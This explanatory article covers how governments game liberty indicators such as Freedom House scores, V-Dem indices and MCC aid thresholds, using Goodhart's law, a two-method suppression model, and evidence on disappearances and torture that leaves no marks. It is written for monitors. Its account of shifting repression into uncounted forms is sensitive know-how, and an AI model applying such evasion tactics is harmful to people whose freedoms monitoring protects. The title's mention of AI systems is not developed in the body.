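# How governments and AI systems can game the indicators that monitor liberty

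## What liberty indicators measure and what counts as gaming them

A liberty indicator is a score, ranking or count meant to show how far people can exercise civil and political freedoms, such as voting in a contested election, criticising a minister in print or getting a fair trial. Nobody can observe such freedom directly, so every indicator rests on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. Aid agencies, investors, diplomats and journalists rely on the results. The monitored actor, meaning the government, agency or AI system whose conduct the indicator should reveal, can usually read the published method as easily as they can.

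On 9 February 2023 Nicaragua's government took 222 political prisoners from their cells, flew them to Washington and moved the same day to strip them of their nationality. Bishop Rolando Álvarez refused to board the plane, and a court sentenced him to 26 years in prison the next day. The expulsions cut any count of the country's political prisoners by roughly 222 overnight without making Nicaragua freer, because the people expelled could no longer vote, publish or organise there. The government may not have been trying to lower the count.

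### From an event to a headline

Malawi's incumbent president accepted defeat in the 2025 general elections. Freedom House, a pro-democracy research group in Washington, then moved the country from Partly Free to Free in its annual survey, *Freedom in the World 2026*.

According to Freedom House's methodology (2026), a team of 134 analysts drafts reports and scores for 195 countries and 13 territories, using news articles, academic studies, reports by nongovernmental organisations, professional contacts and research on the ground. The analysts score each place from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. Ten questions, worth up to 40 points in total, cover political rights (elections, political pluralism and the functioning of government). The other 15, worth up to 60, cover civil liberties (expression and belief, association, the rule of law and personal autonomy). Analysts may also subtract up to four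 points where a government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of a territory. They then defend their proposed scores at regional review meetings before staff and a panel of expert advisers, and Freedom House staff make the final decision.

The points also determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Political rights are scored out of 40 and civil liberties out of 60, but Freedom House gives the two totals equal weight in this rating, so a political rights point counts for about 1.5 times as much as a civil liberties point. The formula sorts each total into one of seven bands, with band one the freest, and averages the two band numbers. A country is Free if its average is 2.5 or lower. An older guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, lists 24 to 29 political rights points as band three and 30 to 35 as band two. A government with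 29 points therefore needs one more to reach band two, while a government with 24 needs six.

Other features of the method also help predict gaming. Analysts start from last year's scores and typically change one only when something happened during the year. They occasionally register gradual change, but a slow tightening is harder to register than a crackdown. The score for whether elected officials determine policy will usually not exceed the average of the two scores for free and fair elections, so a convincing election can raise three scores at once. Analysts also consider whether reputable monitoring organisations approved the vote, so the observers' verdict is an input to the election scores.

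The breadth of the questions makes them harder to game. The question on independent media covers jailed and beaten journalists, but also libel suits, self-censorship, improper influence by owners and the selective distribution of advertising. If a government stops jailing editors and instead withholds advertising from their newspapers, the question still covers what it does, but the evidence is harder to find and the analyst has to judge how much weight to give it.

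The headline comes last. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reported that global freedom declined in 2025 for the 20th consecutive year, with declines in 54 countries and improvements in 35. Newspapers condense the results further, as when L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reduced 25 answers about the US to a single score of 81 out of 100.

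### How V-Dem adjusts for its coders

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects separate answers from several experts, generally aiming for at least five per question and country. It then uses a statistical model to reconcile their answers, whereas Freedom House settles disagreement by discussion.

V-Dem's model assumes that each country has a true level of, say, media freedom in a given year, called *z*. Each coder perceives *z* with some error, then picks a category on the answer scale using personal cut-offs, such as the level above which a country deserves a 3 instead of a 2. A harsh coder has higher cut-offs and gives a 2 where a lenient coder gives a 3, so if V-Dem averaged the raw answers, a country's score would depend on who happened to rate it. The model instead estimates *z*, the cut-offs and the size of each coder's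 errors together. It can separate them because some coders rate more than one country, and because many coders also rate the same short invented cases, which show how strict each coder is. The model gives more weight to coders whose answers track the estimated levels more closely. V-Dem then combines the resulting estimates, each with a range of uncertainty, into indices such as its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1.

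This adjustment corrects well for differences between experts, but much less well for errors they share. If a government has silenced the local press and all five experts depend on what remains of it, their answers will agree, and the model cannot distinguish this agreement from accuracy. Rater bias is error that comes from the experts' standards, information or sympathies rather than from the country rated. It can survive the adjustment when the experts share it, and political scientists dispute how much of it recent scores contain.

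V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline "Unprecedented"* (2026) reported that nearly a quarter of the world's nations were moving towards autocracy in 2025. The United States fell from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries, and its Liberal Democracy Index score dropped by 24 percent. Freedom House lowered the U.S. score for the same year by three points out of 100 and kept the country in its Free category. Both figures could be right, because the Liberal Democracy Index gives great weight to checks on executive power, where V-Dem found most of the damage, while Freedom House spreads its points over topics ranging from elections to the choice of marriage partner. A reader who saw only one of the figures would get a very different idea of how much had changed than a reader who saw only the other.

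V-Dem scores its election indicators only in years with a national election, so those indicators did not change for the United States in 2025. If the institutions that run elections are harmed between votes, those indicators can miss it until the next national election.

### Plain counts

Freedom in the World and most of V-Dem's measures are expert-coded indicators, built from specialists' judgements on questions such as whether an election was free and fair. Objective indicators use facts on which informed observers would agree, such as whether the ruling party lost. They include event counts like the Committee to Protect Journalists' annual census, which counts the journalists in prison on 1 December.

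A rater's mood or politics has little effect on a count of this kind, and anyone can check it name by name. But the count is narrow. The December census leaves out a journalist who was arrested in March and freed in November, as well as one who fled abroad or stopped writing. The monitored actor also knows exactly what to avoid. Broad expert judgement has no such clear rule to exploit, but the experts can be misled or pressured. Both designs can be gamed, but in different ways, which is a reason to read them together.

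The word "objective" also applies to the fact an indicator records, not to the inference drawn from it. Whether a government cut off the internet last year is close to a plain fact, but for fiscal 2026, MCC (2025) used the extent of such shutdowns as a proxy for freedom of speech. A government that keeps the network running but prosecutes people for what they post would score well on that component.

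### Why governments care about their scores

Aid gives governments the clearest incentive to game these indicators. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) makes large grants, called compacts, to poorer countries that meet published standards of governance. It asked Congress for $609 million for fiscal 2027 (*Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, 2026). For years its standards included Freedom House scores above 17 out of 40 for political rights and above 25 out of 60 for civil liberties. As late as fiscal 2025, MCC set fixed minimums for indicators with those two names.

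It no longer applies Freedom House scores directly as a threshold. For fiscal 2026 the agency put two new indicators in their place. Personal Freedom comes from the World Bank's Voice and Accountability score, an aggregate that draws on up to 22 sources. Government Accountability averages a bribery risk index from TRACE, an anti-bribery organisation, with the political score in an index from the Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany. The old pass marks of 25 and 17 remain, and the agency converts the new data to fit them. MCC's *Personal Freedom Indicator* gives the formula for the World Bank score, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5:

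Personal Freedom = 16.16412 × (Voice and Accountability) + 37.23711

A country therefore passes if its Voice and Accountability score is above roughly −0.76. The agency obtained the two constants by using regression to fit the World Bank's series to what the agency's guide calls "the former data source", so the formula still reflects Freedom House's scale. It may also partly reflect Freedom House's judgements, because the World Bank has long used Freedom House ratings among its inputs.

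The threshold still matters. Under MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators, including Personal Freedom and either Government Accountability or a separate corruption indicator. Personal Freedom has a fixed passing score that a government can aim for. Most of the 22 instead compare a country with the median of its income group, so a government cannot know in advance what score will be enough.

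Passing does not guarantee a grant. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, notes that the agency's board may weigh other information, though the vast majority of countries it has selected for compacts had passed. Saldinger (2025), in *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria*, reported that the agency's new scorecard loosened key criteria, notably on corruption. A country may go from failing to passing because the agency changed the test, even if nothing in the country has changed and its government has not gamed the indicator.

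Some governments have offices that work on these indicators. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) described a four-day retreat in October 2026 run by the "MCC Eligibility Office" of Liberia's finance ministry. The following month, allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported that the country had met 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than the minimum, and had cleared the personal freedom hurdle. India has a government unit that follows its standing on global indices. Such an office is evidence that a government cares about its score, but not that it is gaming the score, and it may well be how real reforms get done.

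Investors also give governments a less visible incentive to score well. The credit rating agency Fitch includes the World Bank's governance indicators in its model of government creditworthiness, so opinions about civil liberties can have some effect on what a state pays to borrow. A low score also gives foreign critics and the domestic opposition a number to quote. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied this pressure in *Politics by Number* (2015), using the US government's annual reports on human trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the reports covered them. This is good evidence that monitoring changes laws, but a new law doesn't show whether fewer people were trafficked.

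### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reactivity

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are judged or rewarded by it. The economist Charles Goodhart's original point, made in 1975 about British monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. Similarly, a low number of jailed journalists may go together with a free press as long as nobody rewards governments for it. Once there is a reward, some governments will find an easier way to lower the number than allowing a free press, and the number will no longer be a reliable sign of press freedom.

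In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. If a government closes a dissident newspaper through a tax case because the indicator would have counted an arrest, it corrupts the tax system as well as the indicator.

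Reactivity is a wider term, covering any change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being measured. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used it in 2007 to describe how American law schools reorganised in response to a magazine ranking. It includes honest reform, which is often what an indicator's users hope for. MCC writes in its selection report that its indicators "are not goals in themselves" but proxy measures, and it also credits the Personal Freedom hurdle with creating an incentive to reform. Both statements are reasonable, but attaching an incentive to a proxy measure creates the conditions under which Goodhart's law applies.

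### Four responses to a bad score

Gaming means improving an indicator, or stopping its fall, without a matching improvement in the liberty it stands for. This definition depends on the result and not on the motive, which outsiders can seldom prove. Gaming can also be partial, since a government may earn half of an increase in its score and game the other half. Suppose a government has lost points because it jailed several reporters under a criminal libel law.

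A government may raise its score through real reform by releasing jailed reporters, repealing the law used against them and leaving the press alone afterwards. The same steps count as gaming when they are only for show, for instance if prosecutors reopen the cases under a security law once the review is over. The useful test is whether people can now do something they could not safely do before. Freedom House gives practice more weight than law for this reason, which helps, provided its analysts can see what happens in practice.

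The government may instead criticise the method. Perhaps the analyst relied on a statute that parliament had already repealed, or counted a man jailed for fraud as a jailed reporter. If the rater accepts the point, the score rises while liberty stays the same. A fair correction of this kind should not count as gaming, even though it fits the literal definition, because it brings the score closer to the actual level of liberty rather than further from it. Governments that dislike their scores are sometimes right, and a rater that treats every complaint as an attack will leave its own errors uncorrected.

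Substitution means replacing one form of suppression with another that the indicator counts less or not at all. Here the government frees the reporters, then sends tax inspectors to their newspaper and warns off its advertisers. The number of jailed reporters falls, but the newspaper still cannot publish. Substitution is always gaming, because the score improves as a result of the change in method.

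Pressure on the rater or its sources is also always gaming. The government might refuse visas to researchers, threaten the local lawyers who supply them with cases, or offer a friendly expert a post. A claim that this has happened needs evidence, and harm to a rater is not enough to prove it. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* notes that US aid cuts affected Freedom House, although *Freedom in the World* takes no government money. This shows how exposed a rater's finances can be, but not that anyone made the cuts to influence a rating.

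### Where a monitored actor can intervene

The monitored actor can game an indicator at any step between an event and the headline score, and also when the score is used afterwards. The early steps deserve the most suspicion because later safeguards work only on the information that reaches them. A review panel can challenge an analyst's reasoning, and a statistical model can correct for a harsh coder, but neither can account for an arrest that no one dared to report.

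| Step | What normally happens | What a monitored actor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Police make an arrest, parliament passes a law, voters go to the polls | Suppress in a form that few indicators count, or stage a reform |
| Source | Reporters, local groups and election observers record it | Keep them out, frighten them, or supply friendlier observers |
| Coding | An analyst or a group of experts turns the record into points | Court, threaten or discredit the raters; time events around the period under review |
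| Weighting and adding | A formula combines the answers into a total and a category | Concentrate on answers that lift others, or on a total just short of the next band |
| Publication | The rater issues a ranking and the press reports it | Attack the publisher, or promote a rival index with a kinder result |
| Use | An aid agency or investor applies the score to a decision | Lobby for a different source or a lower threshold |

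## Predicting where suppression will move when an indicator is watched

Economists who study pay have long dealt with a version of this problem. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores rewards them for teaching the basic skills in the test, but not for encouraging curiosity or improving pupils' writing, which standard tests measure badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this example to ask how strongly an employer should reward the tasks it can measure when the same worker also has tasks it cannot measure.

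The best size for a bonus depends on whether the tasks compete for the worker's effort. If they do, a bonus for test scores draws a teacher's time away from whatever the test leaves out, such as discussion, so the best bonus is smaller than it would be if the tested task stood alone. If the tasks help each other, say because fluent readers are easier to teach to write, the best bonus is larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that in the extreme case, where effort moves freely between tasks and the unmeasured one is indispensable, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

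A government monitored by an indicator that counts arrests is in the same position as a teacher judged on test scores. The government gets credit for making fewer arrests but not for making fewer tax raids, so if it cuts arrests, it has more reason to use tax raids.

The fixed-wage result applies less readily to governments. It assumes a worker who will do a fair amount without a bonus and will divide the effort as the employer asks. Many teachers fit that description, but a ruler who jails critics is unlikely to stop because foreigners no longer count the prisoners. An indicator that covers only some forms of suppression can therefore be better than none, even if part of the suppression shifts to forms it doesn't cover.

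### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways a measure can stop tracking the goal behind it. They had both AI and public policy in mind. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a related formal result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on goals that omit things people value. Suppose an aid agency chooses countries by how few journalists they have in prison.

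Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. A count reflects the true level of freedom plus some error, so the countries with the best counts tend to be both freer and luckier than average. In some of them, several prison sentences will have ended in November, just before the annual census. If true differences and errors both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, the best estimate for a country that scores ten points above average is that it is really only five points above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because an analyst who knows the size of the error can adjust for it.

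Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches values at which its usual relationship to the thing it tracks no longer holds. A country with 20 jailed journalists probably has a freer press than one with 40. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because the country may tolerate its reporters or may have no independent reporters left. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*. Their index of repression reaches its maximum if fear stops every activist from organising, even though the police then have nobody to arrest.

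In causal Goodhart, the user of a measure changes it directly and so breaks its link to what it is meant to track. The number of jailed journalists is informative because it reflects how police and courts behave. If diplomats bargain for the release of the people named in the census, the number falls while police and courts behave as before. The releases are worth having, but the lower number is a worse guide to the risk the next reporter faces.

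Adversarial Goodhart, of which substitution is an example, requires another party with goals of its own. The agency's reward can also create the problem it was meant to reduce. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British paid for dead ones. A government would be doing much the same if it arrested activists in spring so that it could release them before an aid decision in autumn.

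Liberty indicators suffer from all four, but the adversarial kind matters most. Random errors help some countries and hurt others, so they largely cancel out over many countries and years. The errors a government chooses all favour it. A government can also deliberately cause the other kinds, for instance by frightening reporters until the count falls to an uninformative zero. A better method doesn't solve the problem, because the government can read the new method too.

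### A ruler with two methods

A small model shows how much suppression might move. A ruler chooses an amount *b* of counted suppression, such as jailing reporters, and an amount *s* of uncounted suppression, such as tax cases against their newspapers. The ruler wants to make the following as large as possible:

12b + 12s − (b² + s²)/2 − bs/2 − pb

Each unit of either kind of suppression brings the ruler a benefit of 12. The squared terms represent drawbacks for the ruler that grow faster than the amount of suppression, because police and tax inspectors become overstretched and the public becomes angrier. The term bs/2 represents overlap, because the ruler gains less from jailing an editor whose newspaper has already closed. The penalty for each counted act is *p*, whether in lost aid, more expensive credit or embarrassment.

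At the ruler's best choice, a little more of either kind of suppression adds nothing to the payoff. That gives two equations:

12 − b − s/2 − p = 0

12 − s − b/2 = 0

The second equation rearranges to s = 12 − b/2, so for every two units of counted suppression the ruler gives up, he or she adds one unit of uncounted suppression. Solving the two equations together gives b = 8 − 4p/3 and s = 8 + 2p/3, as long as b is not negative.

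| Situation | Counted (b) | Uncounted (s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Penalty of 3 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Penalty of 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Penalty of 3, and uncounted acts bring 15 instead of 12 | 2 | 14 | 16 |

A penalty of 3 halves the count but reduces total suppression by only an eighth. A penalty of 6 reduces the count to zero, but three quarters of the original suppression continues. Raising the penalty further has no effect, because the ruler has no counted acts left to give up. The indicator is still of some use, since penalizing counted acts can reduce suppression by a quarter, but the fall in the count overstates the fall in suppression.

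In the last row, uncounted methods have become more rewarding, perhaps because a new law lets officials freeze a newspaper's accounts without going to court. The ruler now jails even fewer reporters, and total suppression is back where it started. A monitor who saw only the number of jailed reporters would report a three-quarters drop since the penalty began.

Titova and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. In their model, the public learns from open repression that an organised opposition exists, which may bring people onto the streets. Concealment avoids this but takes money and effort. When it took less of both in their simulations, visible repression fell and total repression rose. Conversely, if investigators get better at uncovering abuses, concealment becomes harder, and visible repression may rise while the total falls. Donors who rely on the visible part could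 then cut aid to a government whose conduct is improving. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have modelled the related choice between subtle and blatant violations.

### When the example misleads

The total in the table weights counted and uncounted suppression equally, but a unit of one may do more harm than a unit of the other. If uncounted suppression does half as much harm per unit as counted suppression, a penalty of 3 reduces total harm from 12 to 9. If it does twice as much, total harm is 24 whether the penalty is 0, 3 or 6. If it does more than twice as much, every increase in the penalty raises total harm until the count reaches zero.

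*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In this example, the dividing line is where uncounted suppression is exactly twice as harmful as counted suppression. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that, in their more general setting, the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. A massacre that no monitor records would be such a gap.

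Disappearances show why the ratio matters. In *Forced disappearances are on the rise* (The Conversation), Rodwan Abouharb reports that he and Caroline Payne found governments were more likely to switch from killings to disappearances if they had joined the main international treaty on civil and political rights. A disappearance often ends in a killing too, but the family may never learn what happened or recover a body. A fall in recorded killings would therefore be poor evidence of progress in such a country.

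The example also assumes that the two methods partly overlap. If they did not overlap, the penalty would reduce counted suppression and leave uncounted suppression unchanged. If they were perfect substitutes, with an overlap term of bs instead of bs/2, even a tiny penalty would bring the count to zero while total suppression stayed at 12. Some methods instead depend on each other. Police who arrest fewer demonstrators have fewer people to beat in custody, so a penalty on arrests may also reduce uncounted beatings.

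Some of the other assumptions make gaming look easier than it is. The example assumes a ruler who knows the scoring rule, controls the police and can switch methods at once. In practice, a provincial police chief may keep jailing reporters even if the finance ministry would prefer otherwise, and a government may need years to train prosecutors and pass the necessary laws. The first year after an indicator appears is therefore too early to conclude that nobody is substituting one method for another.

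The ruler's critics also stay the same throughout, which can make the results look too good. Real critics may stop organising after a harsh enough crackdown, and the ruler then needs less suppression of either kind. Both *b* and *s* would fall, though people would be no freer. Even a perfect count of acts of suppression would miss the things people no longer dare to do.

### Evidence from a schooling target

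Suppression that no one counts is hard to study. Schooling is easier to study because statisticians record outcomes that no target covers. The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals included a target for every child to complete primary school by 2015, and officials tracked progress partly through enrolment figures. The goals set no such target for secondary schooling.

*The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) compared enrolment before and after 2000 in 114 countries, using data from 1980 to 2010. All its estimates allow for each country's existing trend, and most also allow for the aid it received. Primary enrolment grew faster after 2000 than before, and the gap between it and enrolment at higher levels widened by 1.9 points in the simplest estimate. In the fullest estimate, for countries that score zero on an index of how much economic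 data a government discloses, the gap widened by about 4.8 points in non-democracies and 0.7 in democracies.

They also used a second method, which estimates the long-run balance between the two levels of schooling. It again showed a shift towards primary schooling, but this time openness with data accounted for the differences between countries better than elections did. Less accountable governments shifted more under both methods, but the results differ on which sort of accountability restrains them. Bisbee and colleagues' explanation is that an accountable government already provides roughly the mix of services its citizens want, and would suffer politically for changing it.

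"Substitution" here does not mean that secondary enrolment fell. The sample average for secondary and tertiary education together rose from about 59 percent before the goals to 72 percent after them, while primary enrolment rose from 96 to 103 percent. (The figure can exceed 100 because some pupils are outside the official age range.) The gap between the averages therefore narrowed from 37 points to 30, and widened only relative to what earlier trends and other factors would have predicted. In countries with incomes of up to $1,000 a head, however, the gap itself grew, from 49 points to 52.

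Bisbee and colleagues rightly make no causal claim, because the goals applied to every country at once and left no untouched group for comparison. A wave of new first-graders also takes years to reach secondary school, so the gap could widen for a while even if no government had moved any teachers. Aid for primary education increased after 2000, but they found no robust evidence that it explained the rise in enrolment. The study is much better evidence for the direction of the two-method example than for any particular rate of exchange.

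The study's theory also applies to pass marks like those the Millennium Challenge Corporation sets. In Bisbee and colleagues' model, a government that already meets the target changes nothing, and one that would have to risk losing office to meet it does not try. The governments in between respond. In the earlier example, the ruler's payoff is 96 with no penalty. If a grant depends on reducing counted suppression from 8 to 4, the ruler can do so, raise uncounted suppression to 10 and still have a payoff of 90, so any grant worth more than 6 makes the change worthwhile. Reducing the count to zero would lower the payoff by 24 instead of 6, so a government is likely to do only slightly more than the target requires.

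Evidence about repression itself is thinner. Titova and colleagues compared yearly political killings under Brazil's military regime from 1964 to 1979 with the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that its censors banned. The regime hid the killings, which a truth commission counted decades later, but banned books quite openly. Years with more censorship tended to have fewer killings, with a correlation of −0.45. That fits substitution between open and hidden methods, but it rests on 16 years at most, and banning a novel is a poor substitute for killing an activist. The killings may also have followed the strength of the opposition, independently of censorship.

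### What to ask before looking at a country

A monitor should begin with the indicator's own codebook and ask what a government could do to the same people, for the same purpose, without changing the score. OpenGlobalRights' *Rethinking campaigns on human rights defenders* argued that the usual focus on physical violence leaves a gap in protection, because authoritarian states replace closely watched forms of coercion with others. Human Rights Watch's annual report for 2026 found that many governments now rely on legal, administrative, economic and digital tools, according to The Citizen's *Global repression goes subtle, Human Rights Watch warns*. Mass arrests and violent crackdowns still happen, so a monitor should consider these tools alongside the older ones.

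The monitor then needs to know how much each uncounted method would cost this government. A state with an efficient tax office and obedient judges can bring a ruinous tax case at little extra cost. A state without them would have to build them first, which takes money and time. Changes in cost deserve as much attention as the level, since a modest change cancelled the whole effect of the penalty in the example. A new cybercrime law, a purchase of surveillance equipment or the appointment of a loyal media regulator can lower the cost of an uncounted method, and each may become public before anyone is harmed. Titova and colleagues also cite evidence that less observable repression becomes more common when a regime receives an economic windfall.

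How well an uncounted method replaces a counted one is harder to judge, because it depends on what the government wanted from the counted act. If it jailed an editor to stop a newspaper from publishing, closing the paper over unpaid taxes achieves the same goal. If it wanted to frighten other editors, a quiet tax settlement is a poor replacement, and the government may accept the penalty and keep making arrests. Some repression is public on purpose, and an indicator that counts it will be gamed less.

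In a country where the annual count of jailed journalists has begun to affect aid, the monitor should expect withdrawn advertising and tax cases if newspapers print at home and depend on state advertising. If the main critics publish online from abroad, those methods won't reach them, so blocked websites or pressure on relatives at home are more likely. OpenGlobalRights' *Better data can counteract soft repression* argued that documentation has to change when tactics do, and researchers can use a forecast of this kind to decide which records to start collecting while the old count is still falling. They should write the forecast down before they examine the country's records, because almost every government does something that could look like substitution to someone searching for it afterwards.

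## Checking for coercion in forms that are not counted

Once monitors have written down where they expect suppression to move, they can search the country's records for it there. Torture is the best-studied example of such a shift. An allegation of torture is more credible when a doctor, judge or photographer can see the injuries, so methods that leave no marks produce much less of the evidence that indicators rely on.

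### Torture that leaves no marks

The political scientist Darius Rejali (2002), in *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker*, argued that public monitoring encouraged torturers to use methods that were harder to document. Over the previous thirty years, human rights organisations had publicly exposed torture and held officials responsible for what happened under their authority.

Some of the evidence concerns motive. Rejali quotes an officer who stopped a beating because "it will leave scars and we will get complaints from Amnesty International". According to Titova and colleagues, Brazil's military regime also told its torturers to leave no marks. Other evidence concerns timing. According to the political scientist Will Moore's summary in *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?* (2013), Rejali's later book traced these methods to the United States, Britain and France between 1920 and mid-century,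 when courts began to reject confessions that police had obtained by force. The book's official page, Reed College's *Torture and Democracy*, adds that dictatorships may have tortured more, but that these three democracies pioneered and exported the methods.

The dates fit a broader claim better than the one Rejali made in 2002. Police seem to hide injuries when somebody who might see them has the power to act on them. Amnesty International did not exist until 1961, so its reports cannot explain what police did in the 1920s. Those police were hiding injuries from judges, who could throw out a confession and so prevent a conviction. Monitors should therefore look for this substitution wherever courts, journalists or prison inspectors have recently gained influence, even if the indicator is new or little known.

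The methods may also have spread for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Rejali describes how companies, politicians and engineers turned some of the equipment into an ordinary police tool, and how fear of crime left the public with little sympathy for drug suspects, migrants and homeless people. A police force may copy an ally's training, or buy equipment for routine arrests, without considering Amnesty International. In one American case, publicity instead moved police away from a weapon that leaves few marks. After the press in the 1960s compared a new electric baton to a cattle prod, police stopped using it for crowd control and kept their wooden batons, which injure people more visibly.

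If monitoring drives the shift toward torture that leaves few marks, visible injuries should become rarer soon after scrutiny tightens, starting in the prisons and police stations that outsiders visit. If trade and training drive it, the methods should spread with equipment contracts and military partnerships, even to countries where nobody inspects the cells. Historical evidence shows that some torturers changed their methods to avoid detection, but not how much of the worldwide spread came from that motive. Both explanations may hold in the same country.

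Rejali notes that the physical evidence fades quickly and that doctors miss the few signs unless they know what to look for. If human rights groups train more doctors to recognise these signs, recorded cases will rise even if the police behave as before. Monitors comparing years should therefore find out how many trained examiners were working in each year and how soon after release they saw people.

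It also matters whom the doctors examine. During the Cold War, according to Rejali, even authoritarian governments liked to run their ordinary prisons well, to draw observers' attention away from political prisoners. Since then, the victims of torture have increasingly been ordinary criminal suspects, whom an indicator about dissidents may not cover.

### How courts and elections affect visible injuries

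Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018) tested a related idea across countries in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*. They reasoned that governments mostly torture people whom voters find threatening, so elections give leaders little reason to hide the torture. But powerful courts protect even unpopular minorities, so a leader who may have to answer to a judge gains from being able to deny the abuse.

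Their data came from the Ill-Treatment and Torture project, which codes Amnesty International's allegations and separates torture that scars from torture that does not. Amnesty cannot learn of every case, so their model treats the number of allegations as depending on both how much torture takes place and the chance that Amnesty hears about it, which can differ between countries and years. Twenty allegations could mean that Amnesty learned of half of 40 incidents, or of four fifths of 25.

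Contested elections were associated with more scarring torture, and powerful courts with more torture that leaves no scars. An earlier working paper by Conrad and Moore had also found less non-scarring torture where elections were free and fair, and less scarring torture where courts were independent. Moore wrote that the election result surprised him and that he had not fully accepted it. He and Conrad had tried to eliminate it by adding almost every control variable that colleagues suggested, but it persisted.

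Moore also reported a 2012 survey of Americans in which 23 percent of one group thought that judges, police officers, soldiers or immigration officials should have the authority to use a scarring method on detainees. This supports the premise that many voters tolerate such abuse, but a survey in one country can't explain a pattern across many.

The result on courts is more useful for monitors because it matches what we would expect if governments substituted non-scarring torture for scarring torture. Where judges can act on scars, scarring torture is rarer and other torture is more common. This is only an association, however. Countries with strong courts also tend to have lawyers and clinics that help victims without scars make credible complaints. If the model does not fully account for that difference, strong courts will appear to encourage non-scarring torture even if they only lead to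 more of it being reported.

Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* notes that countries with effective courts are less likely to commit repressive violations overall, even though such courts inadvertently encourage officials to hide torture. It also reports that from 1981 to 1999, over 90 percent of the countries with reports of torture in one year continued to use it the next. If allegations against a government suddenly stop, monitors should check whether its methods have changed before concluding that torture has ended.

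### Other ways to replace an arrest

A government that imprisons a critic usually has to admit to holding them. When it makes a critic disappear, officials deny holding anyone, which keeps the name out of any count of political prisoners. Argentina's truth commission listed nearly 9,000 disappeared people in 1984, after military rule ended. In Guatemala, as Titova and colleagues recount, experts knew during the 1980s that the national police were making dissidents disappear, but the details and extent emerged only years later, through the police's own files and a commission set up under a UN mandate. While disappearances continue, monitors are more likely to find traces of them in families' reports and in court petitions on behalf of missing people than in prison registers.

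Charging a dissident with an ordinary crime hides the political motive but not the imprisonment. Titova and colleagues cite research by Pan, Xu and Xu on regimes that punish dissidents for invented non-political crimes when they could have used real political offences. In June 2025 a court in Azerbaijan sentenced seven journalists, six of them from the investigative outlet Abzas Media, to between seven and a half and nine years in prison on charges that included currency smuggling and tax evasion. A count limited to convictions for political offences would have missed all seven, but the Committee to Protect Journalists had already listed Abzas Media journalists in its census because it looks at why a state jailed someone, not only at the charge.

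Governments can use licensing and travel rules to stop people's work without jailing them. Nicaragua's government cancelled the legal status of 1,500 non-profit organisations in a single day in August 2024. An activist who loses an organisation, a law licence or a passport does not appear in a count of prisoners. Official gazettes and licensing registers often record such decisions, so monitors can compare how often the authorities refuse known critics with how often they refuse everyone else.

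Governments can also slow the internet without cutting it off. In June 2025 Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages for many sites, reported that Russian providers were letting users load only the first 16 kilobytes of anything it delivered, far too little for most modern pages. The network was still running, so an indicator that counts only complete shutdowns would have missed this. However, Russian authorities also shut down mobile internet in many regions that summer. The slowdown added to these shutdowns instead of replacing them, so a count of shutdowns would have risen anyway.

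### What the United Nations' record leaves out

OpenGlobalRights published an analysis of more than 12,000 cases of human rights defenders at risk that a UN special rapporteur took up between 2000 and 2016. Detention made up more than 56 percent of the cases. Administrative measures, such as restrictions on travel or work, appeared in only about 8 percent.

The analysts thought these shares were highly unlikely to reflect what governments were doing. Arrests attract reporters, and many organisations already have the capacity to document them. Activists grow used to smaller obstacles and often start reporting only when the pressure escalates. It is hard to prove that the state was involved in harassment and smear campaigns. The figures therefore describe the cases that reached the UN and do not show that detention is seven times as common as administrative pressure.

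Uneven reporting can also create a false trend. Suppose a government detains 100 activists and bans another 100 from travelling, and the UN learns of 60 percent of the detentions but only 10 percent of the bans. Its files will contain 70 cases. The government then releases 50 of the detainees and bans them from travelling instead. The files now contain 30 detentions and 15 bans, or 45 cases. Recorded cases have fallen by more than a third, although the government is still restricting the same 200 people and only the 50 it released are better off.

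Even figures for detention depend heavily on who collects them. The same analysts compared data from four influential international bodies on 26 countries where political imprisonment was systemic. Amnesty International recorded fewer cases in 2010 than in 2005, the US State Department recorded more, and two UN bodies recorded almost the same number. The analysts attributed the differences mainly to each body's capacity to monitor, and therefore doubted claims that repression was getting worse worldwide. They recommended documenting perpetrators as well as victims. That would particularly help to detect substitution, because the same official may be responsible for both the arrests that stopped and the travel bans that followed.

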